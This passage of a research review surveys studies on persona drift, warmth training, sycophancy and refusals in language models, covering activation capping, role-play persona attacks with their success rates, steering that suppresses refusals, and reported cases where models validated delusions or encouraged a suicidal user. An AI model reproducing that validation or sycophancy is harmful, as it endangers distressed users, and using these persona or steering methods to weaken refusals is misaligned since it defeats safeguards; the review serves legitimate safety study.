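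The researchers then grouped about 15,000 user messages by content. Technical questions, how-to questions and editing requests kept the projection high. The projection was low after users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

The last of these triggers has little to do with intimacy, which suggests that the axis partly measures genre. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis only for measurement, provides some support. It finds that the internal features separating the Assistant from other personas may partly be the same ones that separate it from a story. Someone who talks about a painful childhood is telling a story, so a lower projection might reflect narrative language without any change in how safely the model will behave.

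Coding doesn't always keep a model in its usual persona either. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a long, real coding session at 12 points and continued each copy by asking 23 models unrelated questions, such as what their favorite programming language was. A model that normally says it has no preferences might answer "Python". On a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop had often appeared by the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily after that.

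The two studies don't directly conflict, because naming a favorite language is harmless and this scale rates a model's wording, not its activations. But Ding and colleagues show that a model's manner can change considerably without any emotional talk. The particular session hardly mattered, since shuffled or unrelated coding sessions changed the answers about as much.

### Does the drift build up?

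In the therapy-like conversations, the projection fell over several turns, which could mean that each personal disclosure pushes the model a little further from its default. Lu and colleagues tested how well the content of a user's message predicted the model's next reply. Message content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's projection on the axis (R² = 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how much the projection changed from the previous reply (R² = 0.10).

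The latest message predicts the model's position better than it predicts the change in position. This fits a model that responds mainly to the message it has just received, because the change would then depend just as much on the message before. The result counts against momentum that builds slowly across messages. If each message gave the model a push that added to the earlier ones, the latest message should predict the change well and the position less well, since the position would depend on all the earlier pushes too.

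This isn't conclusive, because in a conversation that gets steadily more personal, the latest message also reflects what came before it. It could therefore predict the position even if the position depends on the whole history. Measuring the projection after the same message with different histories, as in the disclosure experiments, would separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier ones.

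If the latest message matters most, a user who turns from a painful story to a practical request may bring the model back to its default persona just when it needs to refuse. Something similar happened in one of Lu and colleagues' examples, where a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Qwen consistently gave unethical advice at first. A series of ordinary how-to questions then moved its projection back into the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

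### From drift to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested the link between drift and harm in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, with ten questions per role and 2,750 openings in all. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful questions. For each opening, the researchers compared the projection of the first reply with the share of harmful questions the model then answered harmfully.

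The further a model was from the Assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which when squared means that position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Models near the Assistant end very rarely answered harmfully. Distance shows that a model has left its default persona but not which role it has adopted, and among models far from the Assistant end, the rate of harmful answers varied with the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, but the demon answered harmfully more often.

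This test used role instructions, which limits what it shows about counseling-style talk. Telling a model to play a demon gives it a reason to behave badly, and a grieving user gives it no such reason. The role could also have both lowered the projection and produced the harmful answer, without the lower projection causing the answer. Lu and colleagues showed that therapy-like talk causes drift, and that drift caused by role-play is associated with harmful answers. They didn't end the therapy-like conversations with a prohibited request, so they didn't test whether drift caused by confiding is also associated with harmful answers.

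The Assistant Axis may also not be the part of a persona that matters for refusals. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared it with two other directions in small Llama and Qwen models, one for refusing and one for having a compliant character. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The refusal direction's similarity to the Assistant Axis was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, and the compliant direction's was 0.10 and 0.13. If anything, becoming more compliant moved these models slightly toward the Assistant.

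Pushing the activations in the compliant direction cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent or otherwise unusable. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. When Zhong and Li removed the compliant component at a later stage of Llama's computation, its refusal rate rose back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction had no effect. They conclude that the model still computed that it should refuse, but the compliant persona kept the refusal from reaching the reply.

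A persona can therefore control whether a model refuses. But a model might become compliant without moving far along the Assistant Axis, or move far along it and still refuse. Zhong and Li changed the activations directly, so their experiment doesn't show whether a friendly conversation pushes a model in the compliant direction.

### Holding a model near its default

If drift causes harmful replies, preventing it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tried this with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum for the projection and leaves the activations alone as long as they stay above it:

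*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the minimum projection. Suppose there are only two activations, *h* = (1, 3), the axis is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and τ = 5. The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 too low. The formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activations, making them (2.2, 4.6), which raises the projection to exactly 5. The part of *h* at right angles to the axis stays the same. If τ were 2, the projection would already be high enough and nothing would change.

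The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, setting the threshold τ near the Assistant's average projection. A threshold at the average probably also slightly adjusts many ordinary replies. They tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and an instruction to adopt a persona likely to grant that request. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests alone.

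Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Even a 60% reduction from those starting rates would leave between a quarter and about a third of the attacks successful. The models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some. But the researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results on new requests might be somewhat worse.

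The replayed conversations are closer to counseling. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and never to ask for that to change. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind. When the researchers sent the same user messages again with capping on, both models remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognized the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. In a third conversation, capping stopped Qwen from reinforcing a user's belief that it was becoming conscious.

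These examples suggest that a model can leave its default persona and become harmful without anyone attacking it. They don't show how often this happens, since Lu and colleagues report no failure rates for emotional conversations. Capping could also improve a reply that was bad for some other reason, so the improvement doesn't prove that drift caused the harm. The failures were harmful validation rather than weakened refusals, since none of these users asked for anything that the model should have refused to provide.

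### When the model is the client

Philosophical conversations, in which users pressed the models to examine themselves, caused drift, as did therapy-like ones. Khadangi and colleagues combined both kinds of talk in their therapy sessions, where the model was the client. They took their questions from a list therapists use with people, covering early experiences, relationships, failure and hopes for the future. The therapist offered reassurance and followed up on whatever the model brought up.

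ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described pretraining as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment, and safety testing as betrayal, although none of the questions had suggested these comparisons. Gemini wrote more about shame and having to be useful to have worth, Grok about vigilance and the pressure of evaluation, and ChatGPT, more guardedly, about its constraints. Claude declined to be the client, replied that it lacked feelings, and redirected the concern to the user.

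Khadangi and colleagues tested whether the models were just playing a part. Training text contains many memoirs and accounts of therapy, so a model asked about its early years can easily describe its training as a difficult childhood. When a performance review replaced the therapy session, the same themes appeared, and Grok produced even more of them. The researchers conclude that the themes belong to a stable pattern in each model and that the therapy setting mainly determines how emotionally the model expresses them.

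The performance review only partly addresses the objection, because its questions also covered evaluation and limitations. A chatbot also has little personal history besides its training, so any question about its past will tend to lead there. When the researchers told the models to write about themselves in the third person and without emotion, shame disappeared from the answers, but descriptions of training and constraints remained. Those descriptions needn't be evidence of a hidden conflict, since the models really were trained and constrained.

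The anxiety scores look even more like role-play. They varied greatly with the therapist's style, even though the models recognized the questionnaire in every session, so the models were probably giving answers that suited the conversation. Warmth brought out more of the themes in one experiment, but in another it slightly reduced them overall and greatly reduced them in Gemini.

The earlier conversation made little difference overall. The themes became slightly more frequent with each question when that conversation was in the model's context, and slightly less frequent when every question started a new chat.

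Khadangi and colleagues use the phrase "psychometric jailbreaks" in their paper's title but leave refusals to later experiments. Their closest result is that the models fully completed 85.9% of the 800 ordinary tasks, such as requests for recipes, that the researchers inserted into the sessions. The researchers also couldn't check whether the models had moved along anything like the Assistant Axis, because the products were closed. Running the same sessions on open models and ending each with a prohibited request would address both gaps.

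### Do instructions fade?

Developers often set a chatbot's persona with standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and these may lose influence as the conversation grows. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. If it spread its attention evenly, 300 words of instructions would get half of the total in a 600-word conversation but 1% in a 30,000-word one. Real attention is far from even, but as the conversation grows, the model still has more text to weigh alongside the instructions.

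In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues trace this explanation to a 2024 study by Li and others, which found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. In their own experiment, four models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. A new instruction that told the model which behaviors to correct reduced it by 87%, but none of these methods eliminated drift.

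This doesn't prove the original instruction had faded, because a reminder might improve performance even if it hadn't. Ding and colleagues also found that one short exchange restored a model's usual manner after a coding session, but their placebo tests suggested that much of the benefit came from the interruption itself.

Fading instructions are a poor explanation for Lu and colleagues' results. Their models had no standing instructions to fade, because the default persona came from training. Fading should also have affected coding conversations as much as therapy-like ones of the same length. It might even move models toward their default persona, since Leins and colleagues cite research in which models that stopped following a user's instructions returned to their default behavior.

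The explanation is more relevant to commercial chatbots, which do have standing instructions. Such instructions made Fable 5.1 much safer in Anthropic's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm. If they fade during a very long conversation, some of that protection could disappear, whether or not the user is friendly.

### Do conversations settle into a pattern?

An *attractor* is a state a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. The best-known example in language models comes from Anthropic's tests of two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One proposed cause is that each copy answered the other's positive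 tone with a slightly stronger one, so small biases added up.

Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated itself, its replies moved toward the style and content typical of that model, even when neither side had a position to defend. When two different models debated, each tended to move toward the other, though not equally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners a good deal but changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

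A warm user and a warm model might reinforce each other in the same way, although a person, unlike a second copy of the model, may change the subject at any time. Ko and Geiping's experiment had no human participants and didn't test refusals, but it does offer a possible reason why the same friendly conversation could affect one model much more than another. Some models may take on more of their partner's style.

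The default Assistant persona may also be an attractor, a state the model tends to return to. Qwen's return to it after a few how-to questions suggests this. If so, a user would have to keep sending emotional or introspective messages to keep the model out of that persona.

### Emotion representations and agreement

A more specific mechanism involves how a model represents emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, much as Lu and colleagues did with roles. These "emotion vectors" describe patterns in the model's computation, and the researchers emphasize that the vectors don't imply the model feels anything.

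The "loving" vector was active just before Claude replied to each of 12 emotional messages, on subjects from a baby's first steps to the death of a dog. In tests of sycophancy, it was strongest in the parts of a reply that supported an unlikely claim and weaker where the reply gently disagreed. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector to Claude's activations made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher.

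In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted future events. Claude normally explained politely that any matches were probably coincidences. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint with hope. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual.

This is direct evidence that an internal representation related to warmth can make a model accept a false belief. The researchers set the strength of the vector themselves, though, so it's unclear whether an affectionate user would raise it enough to have the same effect. The tests also measured whether the model agreed, not whether it gave prohibited help. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that the "angry" vector was active when Claude refused harmful requests, but that doesn't show that affection would suppress a refusal.

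*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions part of this research. It represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, regardless of context, and averages these lists over a story. The averages reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be read from a model's activations, even when the story never names the emotion. Claude's emotion vectors may therefore partly reflect vocabulary. The criticism doesn't apply to the experiments that added or subtracted a vector, which are the ones relevant to sycophancy.

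Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in Claude's activations. The emotion vectors reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, although the model could still access earlier emotional passages through attention. A user therefore can't put Claude in a good mood that carries over to the next request, as might happen with a person. An hour of affection could affect a refusal only to the extent that the model draws on the earlier text when processing the final request.

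## Does training a model to be warm make it give way more easily?

The experiments so far mostly changed the conversation. Developers can also change the model itself through *warmth training*, further training that makes its replies sound more caring and emotionally close. If warmth and compliance are linked inside a model, this training should make it agree more readily with false claims and perhaps refuse less often.

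The main test comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) at the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply the way a close and supportive friend might put it, without changing the facts. They then trained five models from 2024 (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

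Both versions of each model answered four sets of questions, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers asked each question plainly and also with short additions in which the user might express sadness, say they felt close to the model, or state a wrong answer as their own belief.

### How much accuracy did warmth cost?

On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

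Adding that the user felt close to the model did not significantly change the gap. This was the addition most like rapport, although it was only a sentence or two long.

When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The study's preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a gap of 7.6 points when the user stated no belief. The wrong belief therefore added about 3.4 points, and roughly two thirds of the 11-point gap was not due to sycophancy.

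These averages are lower than the headline figure of 10 to 30 points more errors for warm models, which appears in both the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* and the paper's abstract. The preprint's detailed results show where gaps of that size occurred. The table gives the warm version's extra errors in percentage points, with the four sets of questions combined.

| Model | Plain question | Sadness | False belief | Both |
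|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The researchers tested 18 kinds of message on each model. Only about a third of the 90 combinations of message and model produced a gap of 10 points or more, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The headline range therefore describes the worse cases, and 7.4 points is a better guide to the typical gap. Sadness more than doubled the gap in Qwen-32B and both Llama models but reduced it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

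### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can make a model less capable, so the researchers checked whether this had happened to the warm models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and a set of math problems, except that Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

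In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be terse and unemotional. Across the conditions, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewriting would probably have carried over into the cold replies, so they are an unlikely cause of the warm models' errors.

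In their preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructing models to be warm instead of training them to be. This had a smaller and less consistent effect than training. Llama-70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions but 3.7 points less accurate when a sad user stated a false belief. Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 10.3 when a sad user stated a false belief.

Mistral-Small and Llama-8B had no cold version, which is a significant gap because Mistral-Small lost the most accuracy on plain questions. For the three models with a cold version, warmth training lowered accuracy on those questions by an average of 6.2 points.

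A cold style is also a change of tone. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control, a version trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged. They trained three small models on about ten times as many conversations as Oxford did. On tests drawn from the same four sources, the warm version scored higher than the neutral one in 7 of 12 comparisons, lower in 4 and the same in 1. DeepSeek's general-knowledge score, for example, fell from 49% to 44% after warm training and to 35% after neutral training. The researchers mainly blame the declines on the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual tests.

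This is a serious objection to comparing a warm model only with its original. But it doesn't fully explain the Oxford result, since the cold models had similar training and mostly kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues used small models, which further training may damage more easily. Their questions in this comparison were also plain, several of them multiple choice, and didn't include the sad and mistaken users with whom Oxford's warm models often did worst. Warmth probably did make the larger models lose some accuracy, while much of the loss in small ones may come from retraining itself.

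### Refusals barely changed

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave both versions of each model a standard set of plainly harmful requests, and the warm models refused about as often as the originals. Qwen-32B, GPT-4o and Llama-8B refused about 98% to 99% of the requests in both versions. Llama-70B's refusal rate was 95.4% before warmth training and 93.5% after. Mistral-Small refused only about half, 51.5% before and 52.1% after.

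Mistral-Small is the clearest case because its refusal rate had plenty of room to fall and the same training had made it 15 points less accurate on plain questions. The warm models became more likely to get facts wrong and to accept a user's mistake, but they still refused the same share of harmful requests. If warmth produced a general tendency to give way, refusals should have fallen too. This is direct evidence against a simple link between a warm manner and weak refusals.

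The test was too easy to settle the question. Each request was blatant and came in a single message, and four of the five models refused nearly all of them, so a small change in how firmly they refused would have been hard to detect. Even for Mistral-Small, the margin of error was about 4 points on each rate, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

The requests in the refusal test also expressed no sadness or closeness, so the test could have missed an effect that appears only in emotional conversations. Warmth training had almost no effect on Llama-8B's accuracy on plain questions, but when the user was sad, the warm version's error rate was 13 points higher.

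The training data may also have helped preserve refusals. The researchers drew a sixth of the conversations from those in which ChatGPT had declined or been unable to help, so that the models would still refuse after training. The warm models were therefore trained on examples of kind refusals, although some of these replies were probably ordinary apologies, because the filter selected replies containing phrases such as "I apologize". Training a companion chatbot only on affectionate conversations might produce a different result.

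### Other tests with harmful requests

Cheung and Yang (2026) tested this more directly in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They applied the Oxford rewriting method to four small models and used two sets of harmful requests, one direct and one with various jailbreak techniques. They conclude that warmth training weakens safety, but their results are mixed. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

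| Model | Direct: before | Direct: after | With techniques: before | With techniques: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38 | 52 | 67 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 49 | 78 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 61 | 36 | 78 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 56 | 88 | 82 |

After warmth training, two models complied with direct requests more often and the other two less often. Qwen complied more often with one set of requests and less often with the other. Llama had complied with almost every request before the training, so its refusals could hardly decrease.

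The scoring may explain some of this. For direct requests, a reply counted as complying if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A warm model that said "I'm sorry" in sympathy and then helped would therefore count as refusing, while one that declined gently without using any of the listed phrases would count as complying. Warmth training changes this kind of wording, so the scores could shift even if the model complied just as often as before.

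Cheung and Yang also trained the models on EmpatheticDialogues, an existing collection of emotional conversations. The success rate of direct requests rose from 40% to 75% on Qwen, from 60% to 88% on Mistral and from 37% to 59% on SmolLM3, but fell slightly on Llama. These increases were much larger than those from the Oxford rewriting. However, the comparison did not include a similar but neutral collection, and Cheung and Yang cite earlier research in which training on harmless, unemotional data also weakened safety, so the emotional content may not have been responsible.

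They also looked for a mechanism inside the models, comparing the activation direction for warmth with the one for complying with harmful requests. In three of the four models, the two directions were already nearly perpendicular before warmth training (an average cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.07, ignoring sign). The training reduced the similarity further, including in the two models that then complied with direct requests more often. A growing overlap between the two directions therefore can't explain those increases.

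Shi and colleagues had a model judge whether replies were safe, which avoids the problem with stock phrases. Again, the effect of warm training had no consistent direction. Safe replies were less common after warm training than after neutral training in Llama (79% vs. 84%) and DeepSeek (86% vs. 89%), but more common in Qwen (89% vs. 87%).

They also added emotional sentences to the requests, which the Oxford refusal test didn't do. They used warm versions of Llama and DeepSeek for this, trained on a smaller set of examples chosen to match the tests. Emotional wording lowered Llama's share of safe replies by 1 percentage point and raised DeepSeek's by 4. Happiness consistently produced the lowest or joint lowest share of safe replies of any emotion, with or without warmth training. The samples were small, with at most 200 original requests, but there was no sign that a warm model gives a distressed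 user more harmful help in a single message.

### Training a counselor not to argue

A warm model might also keep refusing but stop pressing its point. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, studied this in motivational interviewing. When a client argues against changing, a counselor can make two opposite mistakes. *Capitulation* is giving up the goal to keep the client comfortable, and *confrontation* is lecturing or pressuring the client.

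The researchers took 452 moments from counseling transcripts at which a client had just resisted, and kept 142 of them for testing. They trained small models with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Let *r* be the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write a reply than the starting model was. For each pair, training minimizes

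−log σ(β · [*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the gap between the two replies grows, so the model learns from whatever distinguishes them. If the rejected replies are all pushy, the model learns to push less.

For each test moment, a judge model compared a trained model's reply with the starting model's and chose which did more to keep working toward the client's goal (persistence) and which better respected the client's position and freedom to choose (attunement). The table shows how often the trained version of Qwen3-8B won, with ties counting as half, so 50% means no difference.

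| Change to the model | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 45% | 81% |
| Imitating good replies | 35% | 52% |
| Training against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| Training against both failures | 42% | 58% |
| Training against confrontation | 40% | 61% |

Training against confrontation made Qwen3 more attuned but less persistent. Persistence fell about as much in the other two models, to 39% in Qwen2.5-7B and 38% in Llama-3.1-8B, but attunement rose clearly only in Llama. With a looser limit on how far training could change Qwen3, its persistence fell to 26% and its attunement rose to 73%. Training against capitulation did little because the models rarely capitulated before training.

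In one test conversation, a client said that they drank five or six beers, but spread over an evening. The starting model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model called the client's comment a good point and agreed that how the drinking happened mattered more than the total. Its reply was polite and contained nothing prohibited, but it left out the concern about binge drinking.

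Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to preference optimization, because a simple instruction raised attunement more than preference optimization did and had no statistically significant effect on persistence. This explanation is doubtful because, in their own comparison, training the model to imitate good replies without preference optimization reduced persistence even more and barely raised attunement.

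The loss was also too subtle to show on a separate 0-to-3 scale, where Qwen3's average persistence score was 2.92 both before and after training against confrontation. It appeared only when the judge compared two replies side by side. Three people with counseling training barely agreed with one another on persistence scores (agreement of 0.13, where 0 is chance), but in side-by-side comparisons their majority agreed with the judge 76% of the time.

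The study measured single replies, and Chen and colleagues don't assume their result extends beyond goals the client chose, so it is weak evidence about refusals. It is more relevant to harmful validation, because a developer who penalizes every lecturing reply may also train away gentle objections to worrying plans.

### Do warmth and agreement have to go together?

Several studies find that warmth and giving way tend to occur together. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), small models played characters with different personalities, and more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of the 13 models. In one of the other four, GPT-OSS 20B, the relationship was reversed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who rate AI replies as more sycophantic also tend to rate them as more empathetic, even though nobody had trained the models specifically for warmth.

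*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions for warmth and sycophancy inside a model also partly overlap. Steering a model away from sycophancy made it less warm, even after the researchers removed the shared part of the two directions. That fits the experiment in which adding a "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic.

Current models show a similar trade-off when told to put accuracy first. *FIGS* tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with this instruction. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but in conversations designed to test for it, seven failed significantly more often to acknowledge the user's feelings. In a smaller test with four models, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

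Other results suggest that a model can be warm without giving way more easily. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) generally rated replies warmest when they offered support along with some balance and analysis, and more flattery didn't make them seem warmer. The exception was advice about personal relationships, where warmth ratings rose again for the most sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that researchers could adjust a model's praise without changing how readily it agreed with false claims.

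Whether a more validating model gives way more easily also depends on the role it plays. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* tested nine leading models and found that information about the user generally made them more emotionally validating. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but they gave up their positions more easily when they acted as social peers.

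Changing the training data can also make a warm model less likely to give way. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and skeptical and paired them with warm, calming replies. On all four models, direct harmful requests succeeded 8 to 29 points less often than after ordinary warmth training, and the replies still scored as warmer than the original model's. On two of the models, however, those requests succeeded slightly more often than they had on the original models.

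Warmth and accuracy therefore seem to trade off by default in some models, because their training text tends to pair kindness with agreement. None of these results suggests that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies properly tests whether a warm model refuses less after a long conversation. The nearest attempt is a pilot by Cheung and Yang, who ran 50 multi-turn attacks on each of two models, one with ordinary warmth training and one trained with their blunt users. Three attacks (6%) succeeded against the first model and one (2%) against the second. They acknowledge that these are too few to support a conclusion. The pilot also didn't include a model without warmth training.

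A proper test would train one copy of a model on warm replies and another on the same replies in a neutral tone. Each copy would then receive the same borderline request after matched warm and neutral conversations. With F again standing for the failure rate, the quantity of interest is

[F(warm model, warm talk) − F(warm model, neutral talk)] − [F(neutral model, warm talk) − F(neutral model, neutral talk)].

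A positive result would mean that warmth training makes a model more susceptible to rapport. Warmth training could also make a model refuse less whatever the user's tone, in which case the warm model would fail more often in both kinds of conversation.

The test should use requests that the neutral model refuses perhaps 80% or 90% of the time, so that the refusal rate has room to fall. Detecting a 10-point difference of this kind would take roughly 400 conversations in each of the four conditions. Repeating the test with all refusals removed from the training data would show whether those refusals protected Oxford's warm models.

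## How can a model stay warm and still hold its limits?

Developers have tried to keep models both warm and firm by rewriting the rules for their behavior, changing their training, and giving them more information about a user's earlier messages. Researchers have also had models choose a type of response before writing one. Most of the results come from OpenAI, and they cover harmful validation and replies to suicidal users better than refusals in general.

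### Accepting a feeling without accepting a belief

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who described the aim as "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs". Clinicians treat psychosis in much the same way, and also steer the conversation toward coping and professional help.

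A sample reply from OpenAI shows how this can work. A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but says that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It doesn't dispute that the user saw something odd in the sky. Because it rejects only the delusional explanation, the user doesn't have to defend everything else. The model also offers calming exercises and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line.

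Under the Model Spec, models should also support users' relationships with other people. In a second sample conversation, a user prefers talking to AI, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, but also that it can be there anytime. Someone already inclined to depend on a chatbot may notice that offer more than the statement that it doesn't replace people.

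The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 takes a similar position in its discussion of honesty. It says Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, but may choose what to emphasize and put it kindly. If someone whose pet died of an illness that they could have caught earlier asks whether they could have done anything differently, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing would have helped. It can point out that what is clear in hindsight wasn't clear at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared.

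A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Current models often stopped acknowledging feelings when researchers told them to put accuracy first, so they may need training to stay accurate while acknowledging feelings.

### Declining only the unsafe part

Rules about feelings and beliefs don't settle what a model should do when a distressed user makes a prohibited request. OpenAI describes its approach, *safe completion*, as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where the model safely can. The model then doesn't have to choose between granting the whole request and cutting off a friendly conversation.

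Suppose a woman has spent an evening telling a chatbot about her mother's funeral and a quarrel with her sister, who hasn't answered her messages for two weeks. She then writes that her sister must be turning the family against her, and asks for help getting into her sister's email to prove it.

A model prone to harmful validation might reply, "After the way she's treated you, you have a right to know what she's saying." That reply endorses both the suspicion and the plan, even though it doesn't explain how to get into the account. A model that replied only "I can't help with that" would protect the sister's privacy but ignore the woman's grief.

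A safe completion might be, "Two weeks of silence, so soon after the funeral, must be painful. I can't tell from that whether she has said anything to your family. I won't help you get into her email, but I can help you write to her." The model acknowledges the woman's feelings, neither confirms nor rejects her belief, and refuses only to help with the break-in. If the woman pleads, the model can respond to her distress in new words while giving the same answer about the email.

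Partial help is riskier than a flat refusal in one way, because a user who keeps getting useful answers on a neighboring subject can ask for slightly more each time, as in the foot-in-the-door experiments.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses the safe-completion rate as its main safety measure, which is how often the model's responses and actions stay within policy. A flat refusal would usually count as safe, so OpenAI also checks how often the model refuses legitimate requests. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. So, at least on OpenAI's own tests, holding a limit didn't require refusing more often overall.

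### Training on conversations with distressed users

For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI wrote detailed guides ("taxonomies") to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. They cover signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and *emotional reliance*, an attachment to the model that crowds out other people or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the models' replies.

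OpenAI then compared the new version with its August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, using an automatic grader to judge whether the replies followed the guides. It also estimated the change in real ChatGPT traffic and had clinicians compare the new model with GPT-4o. The last three columns show the fall in undesired replies as measured by each method. The figures for the automatic test are calculated from the scores.

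| Area | August score | October score | Fall: automatic test | Fall: real traffic | Fall: clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | about 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | about 60% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 95% | about 80% | 42% |

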